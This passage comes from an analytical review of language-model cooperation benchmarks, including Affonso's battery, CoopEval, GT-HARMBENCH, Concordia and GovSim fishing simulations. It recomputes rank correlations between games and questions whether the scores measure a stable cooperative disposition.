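| Anti-reciprocator | Lower than after defection | Higher than after cooperation | 1 (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) |

The data don't fully support the label "grudge-holder". Affonso compares these models to grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after a single defection. But tit-for-tat would also score 0% after defection, so the two rates don't distinguish the strategies. The labels are also applied loosely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2% of the time after cooperation and 1.5% after defection, which fits the definition of a grudge-holder, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

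Across the 25 models, rho between the overall cooperation rate and the rate after cooperation is 0.97, so the battery ranks models almost entirely by how reliably they return cooperation. Ranking them by forgiveness, meaning how often they cooperate after a defection, gives a different order. The most forgiving models were Mistral's Ministral 14B (24.1%), DeepSeek R1 (22.8%) and Llama 3.3 70B (22.2%), none of which is in the top half of the main ranking. Rho between the rate after cooperation and the rate after defection is about −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even within one set of games, then, how often a model returns cooperation is a poor predictor of how often it forgives. A suite with hostile opponents could rank these same models quite differently without any change in how they behave.

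Opponents also affect the size of the gaps between models. Claude Opus 4.6 faced mostly cooperative moves (469, against 179 defections), while Claude Haiku 4.5 faced almost equal numbers of each (2,382 and 2,370). The last column below averages each model's two conditional rates to show what its overall rate would be if half of its opponents' moves had been cooperative. For Opus 4.6, this is (92.8 + 4.5) / 2 = 48.7.

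| Model | Printed rate (%) | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | Opponent's moves that were cooperative (%) | Rate with equal weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 72 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 67 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 56 | 42.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 50 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 37 | 18.3 |
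| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 31 | 1.6 |

Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-4o Mini shrinks from 21 points to about 6, and its lead over Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 32 points to 12. These figures are only illustrative, because opponents' moves partly depend on the model itself. A model that keeps cooperating with tit-for-tat gets cooperation back, and weighting both kinds of move equally removes some of the credit it deserves. The adjustment also leaves out the first round, which has no earlier move to respond to.

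The first round is useful because the opponent has not done anything yet. All four frontier Claude models cooperated in the first round 100% of the time. Judging from the printed totals, GPT-4o Mini did so about 90% of the time and Haiku 4.5 about 66%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o Mini therefore start out similarly, and most of the gap between them arises in later rounds. Haiku is less cooperative from the start, so tougher opponents cannot fully explain its lower rate.

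For comparisons with other suites, the order of the models matters more than the gaps between them, and equal weights barely change the order. The equal-weight ranking correlates with the original at 0.97 across all 25 models, though GPT-4o Mini rises from eighth place to fifth and GPT-5.4 drops from tenth to fourteenth.

### Cooperation in the last round

Two models can have similar average rates and still behave differently when the game is about to end. The paper prints round-by-round figures for nine models, including these:

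| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso distinguishes between models that cooperate to the end, "strategic exploiters" that cooperate until the last round, and models that defect throughout. For comparison, people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas of known length typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round.

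Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not fit these types well. It cooperates about as often as the other Claude models through round nine, but its cooperation rate falls by almost half in the last round. GPT-4.1 is nearly as strategic as Gemini 3 Pro by this measure, so the pattern is not limited to Google's models. The rates also depend on the opponents. Many of the scripted opponents are already defecting by round nine, so Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in the last round may mean that it still cooperates with nearly all the partners that have been cooperating with it.

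The average and last-round cooperation rates correlate at 0.79 across the nine models, but only because the four frontier Claude models lead on both. Among the other five, rho is about −0.2, and last-round rates differ by at most 1.5 points. A test that counted only the last round, or perhaps one with a single round per dilemma, would show almost no difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, whose average cooperation rates are 55 points apart.

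The models' written explanations also differ. Claude Opus 4.6 used words about fairness 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Claude's higher rate would fit a willingness to cooperate for its own sake, but each explanation comes from the same reply as the move, so it is not a separate test of the model's disposition.

### Trust compared with cooperation

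Trust games are a better test of whether cooperation carries over, because sending tokens to a trustee is a different decision from choosing a move in a prisoner's dilemma. Affonso describes trust as showing a "parallel pattern" to cooperation. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, had the lowest trust index, at 0.03, and Claude Opus 4.5, the third most cooperative, had the highest, at 0.66.

Two extremes say nothing about the 23 models between them. The paper doesn't print trust scores for all of these, but it does print averages for each of the seven companies, which are enough to calculate a rank correlation:

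| Company | Models | Mean cooperation | Rank | Mean trust | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2% | 1 | 0.57 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 2 | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8% | 4 | 0.41 | 6 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 32.2% | 5 | 0.44 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3% | 6 | 0.40 | 7 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 7 | 0.59 | 1 | 36 |

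The squared differences add up to 46, so rho = 1 − (6 × 46) / (7 × 48) = 0.18, which is close to no agreement. Meta contributes 36 of the 46 because its only model, Llama 3.3 70B, has the lowest cooperation average and the highest trust average. Ranking the other six companies without Meta reduces the sum to 4 and raises rho to 0.89. A correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

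Neither number deserves much confidence. Llama could reasonably be left out, because a model that cooperates more after its opponent defects may not have understood the game, and its 19.9% may then have little to do with cooperativeness. But a result like Llama's could also count against a general disposition, and dropping models because their results don't fit would guarantee agreement. Company averages also hide differences between models. OpenAI's average, for example, covers both GPT-5 Nano and models with far higher trust scores.

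The individual cooperation rates of the six Anthropic models average 60.2%, not the reported 55.2%, and the averages for OpenAI and Google are also slightly off. When the averages are recalculated from the individual models, rho is 0.21 with Meta and 0.94 without it, so the conclusion is the same. Trust and cooperation may well go together across most of these companies, but a single model is enough to obscure the relationship.

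### Bargaining compared with cooperation

For bargaining, Affonso draws the opposite conclusion. Models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total in cross-play, regardless of how much they cooperated. Affonso suggests that cooperation and aggressive negotiation are "orthogonal," meaning unrelated. If so, a model's general tendency to cooperate would not carry over to softer bargaining.

The paper gives no correlation to support this. Only the 16 cheaper models took part in cross-play, and the most cooperative of them, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 56.8% of the time. The four models that cooperated around 70% of the time were all frontier models, which never bargained against another model, so the cross-play range excludes the most cooperative models.

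The demands were also fairly close together. Two players each name a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100, so an even split is an obvious choice. If most models ask for about 50 tokens for that reason, their demands will correlate only weakly with any other measure, even if the more cooperative models ask for a little less.

Elsewhere in the paper, Affonso reports that Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41% in this game and offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more and offered less. This suggests that cooperative models may bargain more softly. It is some evidence against the claim that the traits are unrelated, though it compares only two groups of models.

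Low demands don't necessarily help anyone. If two models each ask for 36 tokens, 28 go unclaimed. The three-issue negotiation could have tested whether cooperative models are better at creating value, but every negotiation game is scored by the share a model demands.

### The factor analysis

Only one of Affonso's analyses, a principal component analysis, looks for common patterns across the whole battery. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per score. It finds the weighted sum of columns, called a component, that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second component that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If one disposition drove cooperation in every game, the cooperation scores should all have large weights with the same sign on the same component.

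The first component accounts for 24.8% of the variance and the second for 10.1%. In a figure caption, Affonso links the two to "prosociality and strategic competence," but also describes the first as "overall behavioural intensity" and the second as separating games by strategic structure. These are different interpretations, and the inputs don't support the first interpretation over the second.

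Affonso did not enter cooperation rates into the analysis. The columns are five other measures for each game: entropy (how unpredictable the choices are), consistency, first-round rate, endgame shift (the change in the last round) and "dominant rate," presumably the share of the most common choice. Consider a model that always cooperates and another that always defects:

| Measure | Always cooperates | Always defects |
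|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | Maximum | Maximum |
| Endgame shift | 0 | 0 |
| Dominant rate | 100% | 100% |
| First-round rate | 100% | 0% |

Four of the five measures give the most and least cooperative possible players the same score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano could score alike on much of this table because both are predictable. A first component from such data might well measure how consistently a model makes the same choice, which could be a real trait but is not cooperativeness.

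Some of the columns are also bound to correlate, because a model that makes the same choice every time must have zero entropy in any game. This redundancy is a method effect that makes the components look more important than they are. Parallel analysis, a standard check, runs the same calculation on random numbers. Five measures for 38 games would make 190 columns. With 25 models and 190 unrelated columns, the first component would account for about 7% of the variance by chance. If the five measures mostly repeat one another, there are effectively closer to 38 columns, and the figure rises to about 12%. The first component is well above both levels, so models seem to have some habits that carry over from game to game. The second component accounts for 10.1% of the variance, which could be noise.

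A more direct test would correlate the models' cooperation rates for each of the 45 pairs of cooperation games. Affonso has published the trial data needed for this. The frontier models played only 56 to 90 cooperation trials each, or about six to nine per game, so their rates in any single game would be much less reliable than their averages, and this would pull the correlations toward zero. The correlations among the four prisoner's dilemmas would need to be analyzed separately, because agreement between versions of one game is closer to reliability than to validity.

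## Other multi-game batteries

Affonso reports no correlations between individual games, but three other batteries publish each model's score in each game, which is enough to calculate such correlations. A fourth, the Concordia contest, ranks agents that all run on the same model. The batteries give their models different goals, which affects whether there is any ranking to compare.

### Defecting once and cooperating for ten rounds

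*CoopEval* contains the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a trust game in which both players move simultaneously, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 instead. The same incentive to undercut exists at every shared price above 2, so both sellers end up at 2.

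In Tewolde and colleagues' single games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The other five models cooperated so rarely that ranking them isn't meaningful.

The result seems to contradict Affonso's, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. Both models defected in *CoopEval*'s single games. But even a purely selfish player should behave differently in the two settings. With Affonso's payoffs, ten rounds against tit-for-tat are worth:

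| Strategy | Points |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 |

A selfish player who expects tit-for-tat will therefore cooperate in 90% of the moves in this game and never in a single round.

*CoopEval* has its own repeated version, in which each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so an average of four more rounds follow the current one. Two cooperators earn 2 points each per round, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3. If the partner will never cooperate again after a defection, defecting now is worth 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 points, compared with 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 for continuing to cooperate.

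The prompts reinforce this kind of calculation by telling models to maximize their own points. They also hide the name of the game and label the moves A0 and A1. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their moves. The most common reasons for cooperating were the model's own payoff and the search for a stable strategy. In single games, only Gemini argued from trust or the common good, and only in a few replies. A model that does well in *CoopEval* has therefore mainly recognized when cooperating earns it more points.

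### Rankings under different mechanisms

*CoopEval* adds four kinds of mechanism, meaning changes to the rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, as described above.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees what the new partner did in recent rounds. A second version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done.
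- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator move for them. A typical mediator cooperates if everyone delegates to it and defects otherwise.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that reward or penalize particular moves.

The models themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them. The table below gives each model's average payoff over the four games, on the scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation). The reputation column is for the simpler version.

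| Model | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The repetition ranking has a rho of 0.83 with both mediation and contracts, and mediation and contracts have a rho of 0.54 with each other. The reputation ranking nearly reverses the others. Its rho is −0.71 with repetition, −0.43 with mediation and −0.77 with contracts. None of these correlations is significant, because with six models a correlation has to reach 0.89.

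Payoffs are also a poor guide to cooperation, and under reputation, higher payoffs may even indicate less cooperation. In the public goods game, contributing always lowers a player's own payoff by half a unit, so among models that face similar partners, the highest earner contributes the least. Under reputation, Qwen3 30B earned 1.22 in this game and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned 1.01. If partners did not react to earlier moves, this gap would mean that Gemini contributed roughly 30 to 40 percentage points more often. The same calculation for single games gives GPT-4o a contribution rate of about 20%, which matches the rate Tewolde and colleagues observed. Gemini's low rank under reputation thus partly reflects generosity toward free-riders.

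The rankings are also noisy, because Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times. They reran the prisoner's dilemma with small changes to the chance of another round or the number of past rounds players could see, which provides a rough test of reliability. For repetition, the rankings under the five settings correlate with one another at an average rho of 0.51. For the simpler version of reputation, the average is 0.01. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked second in the standard setting and last in three of the other four. The apparent reversal between repetition and reputation therefore deserves little weight.

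The separate results for each game show whether the order holds from one game to the next under a single mechanism. Four games make six pairs:

| Mechanism | Average rho between games | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.53 | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| Repetition | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.71 |
| Reputation, simpler version | −0.04 | −0.43 | 0.77 |

The high agreement under mediation comes almost entirely from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B. Without them, the average rho falls from 0.69 to 0.07. GPT-4o ranked last in all four games and Qwen3 30B ranked fourth or fifth, and both often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but still chose partly at random to stay unpredictable. These two models seem to differ from the others more in competence than in willingness to cooperate.

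Even the payoff ranking depends on which other models are playing. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 30B earned the second-highest payoff in an even mix of the six models. But when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the better-earning models gradually replaced the others, Qwen finished second to last.

### Giving and punishing

Without an instruction to maximize points, models can behave very differently in the same games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s payoffs multiplied by 100. Its prompt gave the model no goal and described matters such as preferable strategies and future interaction as uncertain. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single games, compared with about half in *CoopEval*. In the public goods game, it contributed in 96 of 100, compared with about 20%,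 although givers lost the same proportion of each contribution in both studies.

Besides the missing goal, another possible cause is that *CoopEval* asked GPT-4o to think step by step. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning in the public goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced cooperation by more than half.

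To see whether this applied more widely, Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models, each made up of a standard model and a reasoning model from the same company. Each model played three giving games 100 times:

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
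| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model gave less in all twelve comparisons, but the difference varied greatly. Google's model went from almost always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to almost never doing so, while Claude's rate fell by only 4 points. This variation makes the result easier to reconcile with Affonso's finding that extended reasoning hardly changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation in repeated games.

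Across the eight models, rho between the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game is 0.88, which is significant. However, the two prompts are nearly identical, since both offer Option A, which gives away 100 points that are then doubled, and Option B, which keeps them. Their agreement is therefore closer to a measure of reliability than of validity. The dictator game differs more, because the model picks an amount and the partner makes no decision. Its rho is 0.60 with the public goods game and 0.29 with the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek V3 accounts for much of the disagreement. It gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but cooperated only 3% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

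Reasoning could produce some of this agreement. If reasoning reduces giving in every game, the four standard models will tend to rank above the four reasoning models even if the individual models have no stable disposition.

Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish selfish behavior. Economists often treat this as another form of cooperation because the punisher gives something up to uphold a norm. In two of the three punishment games, the model could spend 6 points to take 30 from a player who had been selfish. That player had been selfish toward the model in one game (second-party punishment) and toward someone else in the other (third-party punishment). The third was an ultimatum game, in which the model named the lowest offer it would accept.

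Reasoning had a less consistent effect here. All four reasoning models punished less than their standard counterparts when they were the victims. In the other two games, the reasoning models from OpenAI and Google also punished less, while those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more. Overall, reasoning reduced punishment in eight of twelve comparisons.

Contributing and punishing were also only weakly correlated. DeepSeek R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet it always punished selfishness toward a third party. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated, and it punished 98% of the time as a bystander but only 13% of the time as the victim. Across the six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, rho between public goods contributions and punishment is 0.31 for second-party punishment and 0.23 for third-party punishment. Six models are too few to rule out a real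 relationship, but R1's failure to contribute is hard to reconcile with a general cooperative disposition that includes punishing free-riders.

In their last experiment, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. In groups with two copies of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until the gap had almost disappeared. In a suite that counted only the later rounds, the two models would have scored about the same on cooperation.

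### Different kinds of conflict in high-stakes stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of results by game, from testing 15 models on 1,535 short stories. GPT-5.1 created the games from suitable entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 1,600 risks from AI. In one story, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. The stories describe the outcomes in words, without points.

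Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the battery has four main kinds of game:

- **Stag hunt:** two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safe and pays less.
- **Chicken:** two drivers head toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does.
- **Battle of the sexes:** both players want to make the same choice, but they disagree about which choice is better.
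- **Coordination:** both players want to make the same choice and have no conflict over which.

A sixth type, with no conflict at all, served as a check, and nearly every model got it right. Each model played against a copy of itself. The score is the share of stories in which the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. Five of the models show how much the order can change:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Battle of the sexes | Coordination |
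|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% | 68% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% | 44% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% | 40% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% | 57% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% | 50% | 88% |

Random variation can't explain differences of this size. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on a sample of the stories, and 92% of the repeated choices matched the model's usual choice.

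Gemini 3 Flash tied for first place in the stag hunt but ranked eleventh in the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player could do the same, because hunting the stag is in a player's own interest if the partner does it too, whereas cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma always lowers the player's own score. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, cooperating in more than half of the prisoner's dilemmas but in under a third of the stag hunts, where the only risk in cooperating is that the partner might not.

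These are the rank correlations between the games for all 15 models:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | 0.55 | | | |
| **Chicken** | 0.46 | 0.10 | | |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.62 | |
| **Coordination** | −0.18 | −0.21 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

With 15 models, a correlation has to reach 0.52 to be significant, and three of the ten correlations do. After a correction for testing ten pairs, the correlation of 0.77 between the two games about making matching choices would still be significant, but the correlation of 0.55 between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt would not.

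This pattern is hard to explain with a single tendency behind all five games. Skill at matching a partner's choice is only weakly related to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected, since the two should be different traits. The correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is some evidence for a narrower willingness to cooperate. The shared story format can't fully explain this correlation, since it would have raised the others as well. But the content of the stories could also produce it, because a model that prefers cautious or responsible-sounding actions would choose to limit weapons in both games, whatever the payoffs.

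The link between the two matching games may also be partly an artifact, because models often picked whichever option was listed first. In a version of the coordination stories that also stated the payoffs, shuffling the options lowered the average score by 10.5 percentage points.

When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time on average. Cooperation this low is close to the floor in *CoopEval*, so much of the ranking in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the story.

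Adding payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect, lowering scores in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by an average of 10.6 points. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two of the smaller models lost 15 to 30 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Such uneven drops can change how the models rank.

Mediators, contracts and similar interventions also affected the models unevenly. Without an intervention, DeepSeek V3.2 was one of the less cooperative models in the stories, averaging 46%, while GPT-5 Mini averaged 67%. Averaged over the interventions, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points and GPT-5 Mini only 4. Rules that favor cooperation can therefore narrow the gaps between models.

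### One model with many agent designs

The Concordia contest covers a wider range of social situations than the other batteries, but it can't rank models because all 25 teams had to use the same one, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding program, which controls the model's memory, the questions it is given and the way it chooses an action. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the contest, which took place at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference.

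The agents talked and acted in five kinds of simulated situation:

| Situation | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants negotiate the price of fruit |
| Labor dispute | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning |
| State formation | Two villages negotiate a defensive alliance against raiders |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different tastes try to choose the same pub |
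| Reality show | Contestants discuss and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma |

Another language model acted as game master and decided what happened after each action. In "resident" scenarios, most characters were copies of the submitted agent. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority among characters with a strategy of their own. The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. An agent's score was its own return, but the organizers designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone. The scoring therefore mainly rewards skill at cooperation, and an agent that made sacrifices for no joint benefit would not score well.

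The organizers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and then recalculated the ranking with four other methods. The broad order was stable, though individual places varied more. Across the 25 entries and a baseline agent, rho is 0.87 between the Elo ranking and the ranking from a method that treats each run as a separate contest. The entry taehun_cgcal ranked fourth by Elo and thirteenth by that method.

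The ranking changed more when the opponents changed. The top five entries and the baseline agent played a final against one another, and taehun_cgcal won. The entry in2ai_megamind, which had been first by Elo, came last, behind the baseline. Rho between the two Elo rankings of these six agents is −0.14. Five of the six had qualified with similarly high scores, which makes a low correlation more likely. Even so, success with the organizers' characters poorly predicted success with other strong agents.

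The published rankings combine all the scenarios, so they don't show whether the best hagglers were also the best at organizing a strike. Smith and colleagues labeled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require and estimated each agent's strength in them. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the top agents and the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. The estimates predicted new scores fairly well for some agents, but for others they were less accurate than assuming the agent would get its average score.

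Every agent ran on Gemma 2, so the differences between them came from the programs built around the model. The best and worst agents were 176 Elo points apart, which on the usual scale means the best would win about 73% of its matches against the worst. Five agents did significantly better than the baseline, and several did significantly worse.

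## Simulations of shared resources and public goods

In most of the batteries' games, only the record of players' moves carries over from one round to the next. Commons simulations add a resource that shrinks when the players take too much, so overuse in one month can ruin a group that would have cooperated later. The best known is *GovSim*, the fishing simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse*. Researchers have since rebuilt it with different stories, supplies of fish and distributions of power, which lets us check whether models rank the same when the game changes.

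### How GovSim works

Each month, five agents privately decide how many tons of fish to catch, and the program carries out all the catches at once. It then reveals who took what, and the agents talk freely. They can propose a limit, complain about a large catch or promise to take less. The remaining fish then double. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the lake with a pasture or with factories that pollute.

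The first harvest comes before the first conversation, so the agents cannot agree on a limit in time to prevent a collapse in month one. *GovSim* scores a group on its survival rate (the share of runs that last all twelve months), its survival time in months and its efficiency (the total catch as a percentage of the sustainable 600 tons). It has two further measures:

- **Equality:** one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 100% if all five agents catch the same amount and 20% if one agent catches everything.
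- **Over-use:** the share of individual catches that exceed a sustainable limit.

Papers set different limits for over-use. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) counts a catch as over-use only if one agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take, which is 50 tons from a full lake. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* reports 100% over-use for five copies of GPT-4o-mini that took 20 tons each, so its limit must be closer to one agent's fair share of 10 tons. The five copies emptied the lake in the first month but scored 100% on equality.

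### What the 2025 reproduction confirmed

The 2024 results are mostly out of date, since they cover models as old as Llama 2. Their main claim was that only the largest models, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, could sustain the lake's fish stock. The reproducibility study reran eight of the original models three times each, and each model got the same pass or fail result as before. Of four newly tested models, only DeepSeek-V3 passed.

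The other claim that held up is that a hint, which *Cooperate or Collapse* calls universalization, helps agents preserve the stock. Each month, the agents learn from the program how much everyone can take before the stock starts to shrink. With this hint, GPT-4o-mini lasted twelve months instead of one, and its average catch per agent rose from 20 tons to 120.

The reproduction also added a version about trash. The agents share a house and have to remove garbage, at a cost to themselves, before the house becomes unlivable. The mathematical structure is the same as in the fishing game, but far more models succeeded. The correlations below use survival time:

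| Version | Models that survived every run | Rho with standard fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fishing | 3 of 12 | |
| Fishing with the hint | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Trash | 8 of 11 | 0.37 |

Neither correlation is significant, and both depend on large groups of tied models. The agents in the trash version sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Perhaps the models have learned from ordinary text that people rotate chores. Changing the language had less effect than changing the story. With Japanese instructions, DeepSeek-V3 survived twelve months, GPT-4o eleven and GPT-4o-mini one, almost the same as in English.

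### Restraint, arithmetic and planning

The hint mainly calculates a limit for the agents and does not appeal to kindness. Its large effect suggests that several of the failing models did not know the limit, rather than that they were unwilling to stick to it. But a stated limit can also work as a norm, so the hint does not fully separate these two explanations.

Self-play makes it even harder to distinguish agents that would sacrifice for others from agents that are only good at managing the fishery. Even a selfish agent gains from restraint over the year, and if it expects its copies to behave as it does, it has little reason to fear that they will take the fish it leaves. A high survival rate therefore shows that a group found a sustainable catch and kept to it, but not that any member would give something up for the others.

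Models that do equally well in self-play can perform differently in mixed groups. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo both survived all twelve months with their own copies. When the reproduction study tested groups of four copies of one model plus one GPT-4o-mini, the DeepSeek-V3 group still survived every run, but the GPT-4-turbo group lasted 3.7 months on average. If GPT-4o-mini takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, 40 tons remain and double to 80. The group then has to limit its catch to 40 tons, half of what is in the lake, to keep the stock from falling further. Only the DeepSeek-V3 groups managed this, although there were just three runs with each model.

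### Eight recent models with less and less fish

Many recent models pass the standard test, so it gives little basis for ranking them. The prompt states the rules, the fair share takes only simple arithmetic to work out, and the score cannot exceed twelve months. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found that *GovSim*'s original over-use measure no longer distinguished between his experimental conditions, because individual agents almost never took more than the whole group's sustainable catch.

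Rehm made the game harder in two ways. Each agent now needs 7 tons per round and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings fall short. The lake's capacity also shrinks in two of the three versions:

| Version | Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal | 56 | 28 | 35 |

In the duress version, the group can survive by saving during the early rounds. In the fatal version, the lake can eventually feed only four agents, so the group has to lose a member or find resources elsewhere. In half of the main runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. These laws could cap catches, redistribute savings or expel members.

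These are the results with lawmaking. Survival means that the lake and at least one agent lasted twelve rounds, and over-harvesting means that the group's total catch exceeded half the lake's capacity.

| Model | Survival, standard | Survival, duress | Survival, fatal | Efficiency, standard | Over-harvested rounds, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 100% | 40% | 60% | 100% | 35% |
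| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 98% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 60% | 97% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 39% | 50% |

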